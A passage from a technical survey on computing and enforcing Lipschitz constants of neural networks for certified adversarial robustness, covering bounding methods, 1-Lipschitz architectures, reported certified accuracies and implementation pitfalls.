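and its Lipschitz constant is 1. The first layer has weights 1 and −1, stacked in a column, and the second has weights 1 and 1 in a row. Each of these matrices has norm √2, so the product bound is 2. If the output passes through a second block of the same kind, nothing changes, because the absolute value of |x| is |x|. Ten blocks in a row still compute |x|, but their product bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

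Both norms overstate how much the network stretches a change in x. When x rises from 3 to 4, the inputs of the two neurons change by 1 and −1, a step of length √2. But the second neuron is off and outputs 0, so the step after the ReLUs is (1, 0), which has length 1. The second layer would stretch a step in the direction (1, 1) by √2, but no change in x produces such a step.

The product bound can also be far larger than the steepest slope in trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer on two-dimensional data, where a grid search can find the steepest slope almost exactly. With four layers, the product bound was 33.0 and the grid search found 6.56. With ten layers, the figures were 19,248 and 17.1. For the image classifier AlexNet, the bound was 3.62 × 10⁷, so an image classified with a margin of 3 would get a certified radius of about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

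Scaman and Virmaux attribute the growth with depth to misaligned directions. The product is exact only if each activation layer maps the direction one matrix stretches most onto the direction the next matrix stretches most. In a wide network where each matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random, an activation layer passes on at most about 1/π of the stretch. With four activation layers, the product is too large by a factor of π⁴, or about 97. Their method, SeqLip, accounts for this misalignment between neighbouring layers. It reduced the bound from 19,248 to 2,463, still 144 times the value the grid search found.

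### Why exact computation is hard

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is a fixed linear map plus a constant, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among all the linear maps that occur. The difficulty is their number. Take a network that simply adds up n neurons,

f(x) = ReLU(w₁ · x) + … + ReLU(w_n · x).

The network's gradient at x is the sum of the vectors w_k whose neurons are on. If the vectors are linearly independent, every combination of on and off neurons occurs at some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum of any subset of the w_k. There are about a million combinations for 20 neurons and about 10⁹⁰ for 300.

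Scaman and Virmaux prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of every two-layer ReLU network in time polynomial in the network's size. They show that, for suitably chosen w_k, finding the constant solves the NP-hard problem of maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube.

Approximating the constant is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, consider perturbations measured by the largest change to any coordinate or by the sum of the absolute changes. They assume the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, and show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) for any c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. When c is small, this factor grows almost in proportion to d.

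Both theorems are worst-case results. They imply that every fast method is very loose on some networks, but these need not be networks that anyone would train. Experiments are needed to determine how loose a method is in practice.

### Bounds from semidefinite programming

The product bound uses only the fact that an activation function never changes faster than its input. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid also never slope downwards, and *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) attributes some of the bound's looseness to ignoring this. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of σ(3x) − σ(2x), where σ is an activation function. If the slope of σ can be anything from −1 to 1, the best bound on the constant is 3 + 2 = 5. If the slope must lie between 0 and 1, the two terms never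 slope in the same direction, and the best bound is 3.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues built a general method, LipSDP, on this property in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Suppose a neuron's input changes by a and its output by u. If the activation function's slope lies between 0 and 1, then u lies between 0 and a, which is equivalent to the quadratic inequality u(a − u) ≥ 0.

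For the absolute value, this is enough to find the exact constant. Let x change by a. The input of the first neuron changes by a and its output by some u, so u² ≤ au. The input of the second changes by −a and its output by some v, so v² ≤ −av. The output of the network changes by u + v, and

(u + v)² = 2u² + 2v² − (u − v)² ≤ 2a(u − v) − (u − v)² ≤ a².

The last step holds because a² − 2aq + q² is a square for any q. The output therefore never changes by more than |a|, and the constant is at most 1. Applying the same argument to each block gives a bound of 1 for the chain of ten as well.

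The proof took each neuron's inequality twice and added the results. LipSDP automates the search for such multipliers. It assigns a nonnegative number to each neuron and asks whether the weighted sum of the neurons' inequalities implies that the squared output change is at most ρ times the squared input change. Since every term is quadratic, the implication holds if a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue. For a network with one hidden layer, the matrix has the blocks

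−ρI and W₁ᵀT in its first row, TW₁ and −2T + W₂ᵀW₂ in its second,

where T is the diagonal matrix of multipliers. Semidefinite programming, a well-understood kind of convex optimisation, finds the multipliers that allow the smallest ρ, and √ρ is then an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

Fazlyab and colleagues needed about 12 minutes on their computer to bound the constant for a network with a single hidden layer of 3,000 neurons. A network with 500 layers of 100 neurons took about as long, but only because they split it into pieces of five layers and multiplied the pieces' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the product bound. A faster version of the method, with one multiplier per layer, took about 4 minutes for the 500-layer network.

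Fazlyab and colleagues also report that their bounds came very close to a lower bound, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. For a ReLU network, that norm is the slope at an input where every neuron is on, but such an input may not exist. Kuang and colleagues give the example y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y). The output z is always zero, so the true constant is 0, but the supposed lower bound is a million. Coming close to that norm is therefore weak evidence that a bound is tight.

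LiPopt, which Latorre, Rolland and Cevher published in 2020, uses the chain rule to write each entry of the gradient as a polynomial in the slopes of the individual neurons. For the absolute value, this polynomial is s₁ − s₂, and for two blocks in a row it is (s₃ − s₄)(s₁ − s₂), with every slope between 0 and 1. The largest value is 1 in both cases. For larger networks, finding this maximum is again hard, so LiPopt solves an easier relaxation that never underestimates it. It exploits sparse connections between layers, which helps mainly with convolutional networks and with pruned ones, in which many weights are zero. Jordan and Dimakis list it as a method for smooth activation functions that can bound both global and local constants.

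### Larger networks, and what the extra computation buys

The matrix in LipSDP grows with the size of the network. In *ECLipsE*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) replace the condition on this matrix with an equivalent set of small conditions, one per layer. Their algorithm then chooses the multipliers layer by layer from the input onwards, taking into account only the next layer's weights. It can lose some accuracy because it never revises earlier choices. A second version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and computes it from a formula, without optimisation. According to Xu and Sivaranjani, doubling the number of layers multiplies the computation by 16 for LipSDP and by 2 for either version of ECLipsE.

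The chain of absolute values shows what each simplification costs (the figures follow from the published formulas):

| Method | One block | Ten blocks |
|---|---|---|
| True constant | 1 | 1 |
| LipSDP | 1 | 1 |
| ECLipsE | 1 | 1 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.41 | 32 |
| Product bound | 2 | 1,024 |

In tests on random networks with 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP exceeded a 15-minute limit at 30 layers, and its faster version did so at 50. The ECLipsE algorithms finished quickly, and their bounds were close to those of the corresponding LipSDP versions whenever LipSDP finished. On 50-layer networks, ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds with 1,000 neurons per layer, while the more accurate ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit once the width reached 300. Xu and Sivaranjani also tested LipDiff, a competing method, on graphics processors. Its values for the 50-layer networks were 10⁴ to 10⁶ times the product bound,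 too large to be useful even if they are correct.

Kuang and colleagues have since questioned how much of this effort is necessary. For a three-layer ReLU network of width 100, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, the product bound was 26.78. ECLipsE lowered it to 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds, and the researchers expected LipSDP to take several times longer. They computed a rescaled product bound of 21.94 in 31 seconds.

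Rescaling works because multiplying a hidden ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Doing this to one neuron of the absolute-value network raises the product bound from 2 to about 1,000. Choosing the scaling that minimizes the product gave more than half of ECLipsE's improvement on the digit network, but it does not help on the absolute-value network, where the original scaling is already the best. LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron is unaffected by such rescaling, which accounts for part of its advantage.

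All of these bounds ignore the biases, which limits their accuracy. The functions tanh(x) + tanh(x) and tanh(x) + tanh(x + 10) have the same weights but different constants. In the first, both neurons are steepest at x = 0, and the constant is 2. In the second, the steep parts lie ten units apart, and the constant is practically 1. Any method that uses only the weights must therefore return at least 2 for both. With d neurons spread out in this way, the bound is too large by a factor of d. Kuang and colleagues prove that the loss of accuracy per layer can grow in proportion to the layer's width, and these losses multiply from layer to layer. A better solver cannot recover the lost accuracy, because the problem it solves does not include the biases.

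### A claimed upper bound that was not one

The original LipSDP paper offered a third version and described it as the most accurate. It added multipliers for pairs of neurons, on the grounds that all neurons share the same activation function. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed by counterexample that this version is wrong.

For two ReLU neurons with inputs z₁ and z₂, the difference of their outputs lies between 0 and z₁ − z₂. A Lipschitz bound compares two evaluations of the network, so the proof needs the same relation to hold for the changes in the neurons' inputs and outputs from one evaluation to the other. That relation fails, for example, when the first neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 1. The inputs change by 1.5 and 1, which differ by 0.5. The outputs change by 0 and 1, which differ by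 −1. The ratio of the output difference to the input difference is −2, but the lemma requires a value between 0 and 1.

Pauli and colleagues then give a network with two tanh neurons for which the resulting "bound" fails completely:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

The function f closely follows the cosine between −π/2 and π/2, and its slope at x = −1 is about 0.93. The two neurons have the same incoming weight, so their inputs always change by the same amount. The false lemma then implies that their outputs also change by the same amount. Since the network subtracts one output from the other, f would have to be constant. The program therefore accepts any positive number as an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. If 0.001 were used as the bound, a certified radius would be at least 929 times as large as the true constant allows.

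The versions with one multiplier per neuron or per layer do not use the lemma and remain valid. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) states the theorem in this corrected form. By then, the mistake had spread to Chordal-LipSDP, a faster variant from 2022. Xu and Sivaranjani note that it gives valid bounds in only one of its settings. They also leave SeqLip out of their comparison. On all but small networks, SeqLip uses a greedy search for a maximum, and its result can fall below the true constant if the search misses that maximum.

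These cases weaken the claim that a computed constant involves no assumptions, since the user still relies on a proof and on software. This differs in kind from relying on a stated B, because anyone can reread the proof, and anyone with the weights can safely evaluate the network at any input to look for a slope steeper than the claimed bound. One such slope disproves the bound, although failing to find one does not prove it. Pauli and colleagues found the fault in this bound using only two neurons.

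### Global and local constants

Even the exact global constant can give a small certified radius, because the steepest region anywhere in the input space determines the radius everywhere. Suppose a classifier has a single score and decides by its sign. The class at x then cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/L. Let

f(x) = x + 99 · ReLU(x − 10).

If a network's score has slope 1 below x = 10 and slope 100 above it, its global Lipschitz constant is 100. At x = 2 the score is 2, so the certified radius is 2/100 = 0.02. The nearest point where the sign changes is x = 0, at a distance of 2. The certified radius is 100 times smaller than this distance because of the slope above x = 10, where there may not be any realistic inputs. For an image classifier, the global constant covers every array of numbers of the right size, including arrays with impossible pixel values.

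A local constant avoids this loss. Within a distance of 8 from x = 2, the input of the ReLU neuron lies between −16 and 0, so the neuron stays off and the slope is exactly 1. The certified radius is the smaller of 8 and 2/1, which is 2 and equals the true distance. Within a distance of 9, the neuron's input could reach 1 and the neuron might switch on, so the bound returns to 100.

The same calculation works layer by layer in larger networks. One computes an interval for each neuron's input over the region, fixes the slope of every neuron whose interval excludes zero, and lets the other slopes range between 0 and 1. This calculation uses the biases, which the global methods ignore. If the region is small enough, no neuron can switch, so the network is linear throughout the region and the local constant is the norm of one matrix. As the region grows, the intervals widen and the bound gets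 worse.

Jordan and Dimakis measured both effects against exact values. Their method, LipMIP, represents each neuron's state with a binary variable and uses a mixed-integer solver to find the steepest slope in the region. This takes exponential time in the worst case, but stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. They tested two sets of networks. The first had three hidden layers of 20 neurons and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and the region allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The second took ten artificial inputs, and the region was the whole unit cube.

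| Method | Excess over the exact value, digits | Time, digits | Excess, unit cube | Time, unit cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP (exact, local) | 0% | 69 s | 0% | 39 s |
| Linear relaxation of LipMIP (local) | 39% | 0.2 s | 362% | 0.03 s |
| FastLip (local, from intervals) | 63% | 0.002 s | 388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP (global) | 114% | 21 s | 39% | 3 s |
| Product bound (global) | 213% | under 0.001 s | 997% | under 0.001 s |

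In the small region around a digit, FastLip was tighter than LipSDP and took about a ten-thousandth of the time. Over the whole cube, where intervals give little information about most neurons, LipSDP was far tighter. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two global methods because they bound the Euclidean constant, and part of their excess comes from converting it to the norm that Jordan and Dimakis used. In another experiment, on artificial data, the estimates moved further from the exact value as training went on, so looseness measured on an untrained network can be misleading.

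How much a local constant helps depends on the network. For the small network of Tsuzuku and colleagues, the global constant was hardly larger than the local one. A local calculation can help even there, because fixing some of the slopes tightens both the constant and the computed bound on it.

Recent work tries to combine the accuracy of semidefinite methods with local information. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) keeps the layer-by-layer scheme of ECLipsE but gives each neuron its own range of slopes. As it works toward the output, it also bounds each neuron's local constant, which limits how far that neuron's input can move within the region. This gives a proven upper bound on the local constant of the whole network.

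Researchers have also developed exact methods. *ExLipBaB* (2026) uses branch and bound to compute the constant over a region for any network made of linear pieces. It groups the pieces into subproblems and computes an upper bound for each, then repeatedly splits the subproblem with the largest bound. It also keeps overall upper and lower bounds on the constant, which is known exactly once the two meet. The hardness theorems still apply, so the splitting will take exponentially long on some networks.

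A local constant holds for only one region, so even with a better algorithm it has to be recomputed for each new region, whereas a global constant is computed once for all inputs. At 69 seconds per image, LipMIP would take eight days to certify 10,000 test images one after another on a network with only 60 hidden neurons. FastLip would take 20 seconds. A user who has to certify each input as it arrives will often accept the looser bound, or will bound the scores over the region directly, without a constant.

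## The view that the network should be built to have a known constant

How loose a computed bound is depends on the weights, so a designer can restrict training to networks whose constant is easy to bound, instead of training freely and computing a bound afterwards. If every layer is "1-Lipschitz", meaning that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, no layer increases the distance between two inputs, and neither does the whole network, however many layers it has. The product bound is then also 1, and the certified radius at an input with margin M is M/√2. The forward pass that makes the prediction also gives M, so the certificate requires almost no extra computation.

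Setting the constant to 1 has no advantage in itself, because rescaling the scores changes the constant but not the certified radius. The designer needs layers for which the product bound is nearly exact, and a training method that produces large margins under that bound. Brau and colleagues give an example using a picture from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary 56-layer network classified the picture with a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero at a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same picture.

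Certificates that are quick to compute matter most when one input needs many of them, as in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel and each pixel has its own margin and certified radius Rᵢ. A perturbation of length ε moves the combined vector of all the pixels' scores by at most Lε, and changing the class of pixel i requires moving that pixel's scores by at least L·Rᵢ. Since the pixels have separate scores, the squares of these movements add up, so an attacker can change a group of pixels together only if the sum of their Rᵢ² is at most ε². For example, suppose four correctly classified pixels have radii 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and ε = 0.25, so ε² = 0.0625. The squared radii sum to 0.06 for the three weakest pixels and 0.31 for all four, so at least one pixel stays correct.

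Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, use this calculation to certify street scenes of 1024 by 1024 pixels in under 0.1 seconds each. They measured it to be about 600 times as fast as randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the input.

### Layers that never increase a distance

The simplest construction is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Suppose a matrix stretches three perpendicular directions by factors of 4, 2 and 0.5 (its singular values). Normalisation changes these factors to 1, 0.5 and 0.125. The layer is then 1-Lipschitz, but a difference between two images along the third direction shrinks to one-eighth of its length. Three such layers in a row could shrink it to 0.2%, and the margin between the classes shrinks with it.

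In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) therefore also tried a cap that lowers only the factors above a chosen limit. With a limit of 1, the same matrix would have factors of 1, 1 and 0.5.

An orthogonal matrix, one with WᵀW = I, scales every direction by a factor of 1. This prevents the misalignment between layers that causes much of the product bound's looseness.

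A gradient step normally destroys orthogonality, and Brau and colleagues sort the remedies by where they intervene. One can add a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss, but this only brings the matrix close to orthogonality. One can instead train an unrestricted matrix θ and compute the weights from it by a formula whose result is always orthogonal. The Cayley transform is an example:

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with A = θ − θᵀ.

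When W is 2 × 2, A contains a single free number a, and W is a rotation by 2 arctan(a). A value of a = 0 gives no rotation, and a = 1 gives a quarter turn. Every value of a is allowed, so ordinary gradient descent can run on θ without any check.

Convolutional layers, which apply one small filter at every position of an image, are harder to treat this way. A Fourier transform turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate matrix for each frequency. The designer can make each matrix orthogonal, but each layer then has to transform its input and transform the result back.

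A third approach changes the optimiser so that the weight matrices stay orthogonal. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) multiply each weight matrix at every step by exp(S), where S is a small matrix derived from the gradient that satisfies Sᵀ = −S. The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal, so the product is too. Because S is small, a few terms of the series for exp(S) usually suffice. Once per pass through the data, the method replaces each weight matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

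Hu and colleagues also avoid convolutions. They prove that a wrap-around convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image or flips its sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. This reduced the computation enough to train networks with one and two billion parameters.

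The quadratic inequality behind LipSDP leads to another kind of layer, which includes the activation function. The layer that Meunier and co-workers proposed in 2022 computes

f(x) = x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θᵀ ReLU(θx + b).

Let the input change by Δ. The neurons' inputs change by a = θΔ and their outputs by some vector u, and since ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, ‖u‖² ≤ a · u. The squared length of the output's change is

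‖Δ‖² − (4/‖θ‖²) a · u + (4/‖θ‖⁴) ‖θᵀu‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖² − (4/‖θ‖²)(a · u − ‖u‖²) ≤ ‖Δ‖².

The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz for every θ. A later version, SLL, replaces the single number ‖θ‖² with a diagonal matrix D that holds one scale per neuron. The same proof works whenever D − θθᵀ has no negative eigenvalue, and SLL's formula for D ensures this for every θ, so training needs no solver. If two neurons have perpendicular weight vectors of lengths 10 and 1, the older layer divides both neurons' contributions by 100, while SLL divides the second neuron's by 1.

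### Activations that preserve length

Orthogonal weights preserve the length of a vector, so only the activation function can shorten it. ReLU does this whenever it replaces a negative number with zero. Huster and co-workers argued in 2018 that norm-bounded ReLU networks cannot represent even some very simple functions without reducing their slope. The absolute value is the standard example, and the proof for one hidden layer is short.

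Let neuron k have incoming weight w_k and outgoing weight v_k, where the vectors w and v each have length at most 1. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the absolute values of the products v_k w_k sum to at most 1. The network's slope at x is the sum of v_k w_k over the neurons active at x. For the slope to be s when x > 0, the positive products must sum to at least s, and for it to be −s when x < 0, the negative products must sum to −s or less. The absolute values therefore sum to at least 2s, so s is at most 1/2, and the steepest multiple of |x| that the network can represent is |x|/2.

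This halves the certified radius. Suppose the class should change where |x| = 1. The network's score is then at most |x|/2 − 1/2, so at x = 3 it certifies a radius of at most 1, although the boundary is 2 away. Brau and colleagues credit Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) with the general result that stacks of norm-bounded ReLU layers cannot represent |x| at full slope.

Anil and co-workers also proposed a remedy, an activation function called GroupSort that divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so the vector keeps its norm. With groups of two, a version called MinMax, a network can compute the absolute value using two layers of norm exactly 1. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second layer, with weights (1, −1)/√2, returns |x|.

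ReLU also works if the layer has a suitable form. With θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer of Meunier and co-workers computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which is −|x|. The 2018 objection therefore holds for plain stacks of norm-bounded ReLU layers but not for 1-Lipschitz networks in general. Anil and co-workers proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed region. A 2025 theorem by Murari and co-workers gives the same result for 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Brau and colleagues point out two gaps. The GroupSort result limits the weights in a norm based on the largest coordinate, so it does not carry over directly to the Euclidean certificate. Both theorems also cover only networks with a single output, whereas a classifier with ten classes has ten outputs.

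### Training for margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have useless certificates if its margins are close to zero. An input counts towards certified accuracy at radius ε only if the correct class leads by more than √2 · ε. The required lead is about 0.2 for ε = 36/255, a radius many papers use, and about 1.41 for ε = 1.

The most direct training loss is max(0, √2 · ε − M), where M is the lead of the correct class. It penalises examples whose lead is below √2 · ε and is zero for the rest. Other losses subtract an offset from the correct class's score before computing the usual cross-entropy, so that the correct class has to lead by more than the offset. A temperature then controls how strongly the loss continues to favour a larger lead on examples that already meet this condition. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean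 accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

GloRo (Leino et al., 2021) adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · Lε. If the artificial class scores highest, the certificate fails, so training with an ordinary classification loss pushes the network to be both correct and certifiable.

These losses matter because the network cannot raise its margins by scaling up all its scores. It can raise them only by moving its decision boundary further from the training images. There is a limit to this, because the certified radii of two images of different classes cannot add up to more than the distance between them.

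### Certified accuracy in 2026

Hu and colleagues report the following percentages for CIFAR-10. The networks they compare with their own include BRONet, a convolutional network from 2025, and AOL, from 2022. "Generated" means that the training set also contained synthetic images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Extra images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
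|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136M | none | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68M | none | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | none | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | none | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68M | generated | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512M | generated | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. LiResNet is an earlier design from 2023.

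| Radius | Network | Parameters | Extra images | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | LiResNet | 51M | none | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| 36/255 | BRONet | 86M | generated | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2B | none | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| 1 | LiResNet | 51M | none | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| 1 | LipNeXt | 2B | none | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The radii are small. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. A perturbation of length 36/255 could change one value by 36 steps or, if spread evenly over the image, every value by about two-thirds of a step. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of length 1 spread evenly also changes each value by about two-thirds of a step.

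At radius 1, LipNeXt improves on LiResNet by 8 percentage points. At 36/255, it leads BRONet trained with generated images by only half a point, despite having more than twenty times as many parameters.

### What the constraint costs

The best clean accuracy in the table is close to that of ordinary networks, which exceed 95% on CIFAR-10, but the certified accuracies are much lower. The ImageNet results show more directly how much training for robustness lowers clean accuracy. The same two-billion-parameter design reaches 57.0% clean accuracy when trained for the smaller radius and 41.0% when trained for the larger one.

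The Lipschitz constraint alone does not cause this drawback. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) cites evidence that images of different classes in the standard datasets are further apart than twice the usual radii. If so, some 1-Lipschitz function classifies every image correctly with a certificate at that radius. One example is the signed distance to a suitable decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function never changes faster than its input, and the certificate it gives is exact.

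The problem, according to Leino, is that most networks in this field, including those with ReLU and MinMax activations, are piecewise linear, and a distance function generally is not. Suppose class A is the region where x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, and class B is the rest of the plane. The score max(x₁, x₂) is 1-Lipschitz and has the correct sign everywhere. At (0.9, 0.9) it gives a certified radius of 0.9, but the nearest point of class A is the origin, at a distance of 1.27. Where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, the exact score would be √(x₁² + x₂²). Its contours there are arcs of circles, and a piecewise linear function cannot have curved contours.

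The loss gets worse in higher dimensions. With d coordinates and a required radius ε, the score max(x₁, …, x_d) leaves a cube of side ε next to the corner without a certificate. Only the points of the cube within ε of the corner lack robustness at that radius, and they fill 79% of the cube in two dimensions, 52% in three and 0.25% in ten. The far corner of the cube lies √d · ε from the boundary and still gets no certificate at ε.

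Leino proves that Lipschitz certification therefore cannot be exact for every decision boundary that piecewise linear networks can form, even if the Lipschitz constant is exact. Additional linear pieces can approximate the arcs as closely as desired, so the theorem implies that larger networks are needed, not that accuracy is limited. LipNeXt's results are consistent with this, although they don't test it. Quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% on a 400-class subset of ImageNet. Leino suspects that larger networks will generalise less well and recommends smooth activation functions instead.

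A larger network can be less robust when data are scarce. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the larger LipNeXt has better clean accuracy than the smaller one but is 2.6 points worse at the largest radius. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) identify the amount of training data as the main factor in robust performance on datasets such as CIFAR-10. They also construct a case in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes exponentially many examples. According to measurements summarised by Brau and colleagues, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, gaining 20 points would require sixteen times as much data.

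Some of the shortfall also comes from the certificates rather than the networks. *LiST* (2026) describes certified accuracy as a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under known attacks as an upper bound. The gap can be wide. For a small CIFAR-10 network trained with GloRo, Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, certified 46.1% of the test images at radius 0.141, and attacks succeeded on 33.4%. The robustness of the remaining 20.5% is unknown.

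A network with a small Lipschitz bound need not be less accurate than one trained without controlling the bound. Newhouse and colleagues trained two simple networks on CIFAR-10 that both reached about 45% accuracy. One had a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8, and the other, trained with capped weights and a different optimiser, had a bound of 15.2. The second also kept more of its accuracy under attack. Neither network is accurate by current standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best achievable trade-off.

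### Attention has no global constant

The networks in the tables do not use attention, the central mechanism of transformers. For each part of the input, or token, attention computes a weighted average of all the tokens, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match. Without the trained matrices, the output for token xᵢ is the average of all xⱼ with weights proportional to exp(xᵢ · xⱼ), so the input appears in both the values and the weights.

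Three tokens that are single numbers, q, s and −s, are enough to show the consequence. The output for the first is

(q·exp(q²) + s·exp(qs) − s·exp(−qs)) / (exp(q²) + exp(qs) + exp(−qs)).

When dot-product self-attention with query, key and value weights of 1 is applied to the scalar tokens q, s and −s, the output for q has slope (1 + 2s²)/3 at q = 0. The slope is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. A small increase in q shifts attention from −s to s, and the effect on the output grows with the distance between them. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no finite Lipschitz constant holds over the whole input space. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved this for standard dot-product attention in 2021. A finite constant does exist if the tokens are bounded in size.

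One repair replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance. Brau and colleagues note, however, that the resulting bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, also needs replacing. It divides by the spread of a token's entries, so it amplifies changes without limit as that spread approaches zero.

Newhouse and colleagues kept dot-product attention but divided the dot products by the dimension d instead of √d, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz as long as no token exceeds unit size. They removed layer normalisation and limited the norm of every weight matrix throughout training. They also replaced the ordinary residual connection, x + g(x), with the weighted average ((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·g(x), where N is the number of layers. When g is 1-Lipschitz, the ordinary connection can double the constant at each layer, while the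 average has a constant of at most 1.

Newhouse and colleagues trained a transformer with 145 million parameters and weight norms of at most 1. It had a Lipschitz bound of 10 and correctly predicted 21.2% of the next tokens in internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline transformer. To match the baseline, they had to allow norms of up to 16 and train on four times as much text, which raised the proved bound to 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, a margin of 1,000 would give a certified radius of around 10⁻²⁶¹, which is too small to represent in the usual 32-bit format, where the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

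The bound becomes enormous because tokens may now exceed unit size. The constant for attention grows with the largest size they could reach, and these constants multiply from layer to layer. The real network probably stays far from that worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. So the experiment does not establish that an accurate transformer must be very sensitive. At full accuracy, however, enforcing a constant by design again gave a loose bound, which the design was supposed to prevent. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

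### From the proof to the running program

A network designed to be 1-Lipschitz can fail to be 1-Lipschitz when implemented. One cause is the power method, which approaches a spectral norm from below. For example, if a matrix stretches two perpendicular directions by 2 and 1.9, and the method starts at (0.1, 1), close to the weaker direction, its estimate after ten steps is only 1.907 instead of 2. If ten layers all have this error, the computed product of their norms is 38% too small and every certified radius is 1.6 times as large as it should be.

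Gram iteration avoids the problem by approaching the norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm. It then repeatedly replaces the matrix A with AᵀA, which squares the spectral norm, and takes the corresponding root of the new Frobenius norm. For the same matrix, the bounds begin 2.76, 2.32, 2.13, and the fifth step gives 2.001. Stopping early makes the certificate smaller but leaves it sound. Murray found that plain Frobenius-type bounds overestimated the hidden layers' norms by factors of 4 to 16, and the products over all layers by 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, so the iterations are worth the effort.

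Software errors can also make certificates invalid. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the original GloRo code. They took an ordinary network for handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. This leaves the network's function essentially unchanged, but the code computed ever smaller Lipschitz constants and eventually reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. A second flaw made the code certify any input whose class scores were all equal, even though the margin there is zero.

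Their own certifier uses Gram iteration in exact fractions, and they wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a proof that the code meets its specification. This rules out the two flaws, as well as any rounding in the certifier itself. But the proof assumes the network computes with real numbers, while deployed networks round after every operation.

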